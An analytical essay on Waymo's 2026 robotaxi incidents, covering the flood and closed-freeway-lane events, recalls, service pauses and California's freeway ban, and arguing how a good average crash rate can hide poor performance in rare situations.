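On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo narrowed the operating envelope the same day by tightening its weather limits. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns all of them, so the recall required no garage visits. The company treated the narrower envelope as an interim remedy. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), records that the final remedy was still under development in May.

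Narrowing the envelope is attractive because it is fast. Engineers may need months to teach a car to judge water, but they can close a road on its map in an afternoon. Narrowing works only if somebody can recognise the excluded condition before the car meets it. The new limit excluded only floods that someone had predicted. In Atlanta a month later, the car got stuck in a flood before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's own triggers had taken effect.

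Waymo then paused service in six southern cities. In November it acted earlier. It suspended Bay Area service on 18 November during heavy rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026), and the following weekend it announced another pause before the next storms arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that this pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of severe rain and very high tides. Clearing the streets in advance also keeps hundreds of cars from leaving their envelope together. However, people lose the service whenever the forecast is bad, including on days when the streets stay dry. In this case the city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel anyway.

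### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had to use this remedy twice on freeways. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then lifted the restrictions after changing how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the company restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had software meant to help it recognise construction zones and slow down in them.

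The incidents resumed in the autumn, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the recall documents described by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November and another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on 6 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

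Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it was still working on a permanent remedy. The ban remains until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work.

A limit defined by closed lanes is hard to enforce, because a car that fails to detect a closed lane will also fail to detect that it has reached its limit. A map of planned closures helps, but it will miss lanes that crews close after a crash or when they start work early. A ban on all freeways is much easier to enforce, because every freeway is on the map and does not move. But it is also much cruder, and excludes a great many miles that the cars could have driven safely.

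The crude limit also moves the risk, because a trip that would have used the freeway now goes through streets with pedestrians, cyclists and junctions, or the passenger takes another car. Whether people are safer as a result depends on how the cars perform on those streets and on who would have driven otherwise.

### A good average and a bad tail

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cites alongside the two November recalls. The comparison is Waymo's own, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) gives it some outside support. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year because the fleet grew.

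Robotaxis could have these figures and still handle rare situations badly. Suppose people have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles and robotaxis have one, which is 95% fewer. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a closed lane or an emergency scene, and people crash ten times as often there. In every 100 million miles they drive, people would then have 0.02 serious crashes at such places. If half of the robotaxis' serious crashes happen there, they would have 0.5 over the same distance. That is 25 times as many as people have at these scenes, even though the robotaxis have one-twentieth as many overall.

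Most of the incidents don't count toward a crash average. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane events, so they don't change its crash record, although some of them put construction workers at risk. Blocking an ambulance isn't a crash either, even if the patient dies. The average also covers only the years so far, which include a blackout but no major earthquake with thousands of robotaxis on the roads. If harm has a heavy tail, a few such days could account for much of the long-run total, as the largest floods do for some rivers.

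The average still matters. If the 95% figure is accurate, replacing human drivers with these cars would prevent many deaths, and a regulator who kept the fleet off the road because of closed lanes would probably cause more harm than the cars do. Restricting the cars to the places where the average was measured keeps most of the benefit. California's ban does roughly that, since it leaves surface streets open.

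In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the federal regulator, wrote to robotaxi companies that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases", according to Stumpf, in *'Public Trust Is Earned'*. The letter described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the agency, had made a similar point about the blackout, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time". A situation that is rare for one car can be frequent across a fleet. If each car meets a particular kind of emergency scene once a year, a fleet of 4,488 meets about 12 a day.

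A Waymo spokesperson described its recalls to Engadget as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as the company expands into more complex driving environments (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). That description is partly fair, because a company that looks for faults and reports them will file more recalls than one that doesn't. The second November recall fits it well. That recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and the officer was then briefly hidden from view, and Waymo had finished updating its cars before filing it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The closed-lane recall fits less well, because cars were again entering closed lanes about three months after the whole driverless fleet had received the June remedy.
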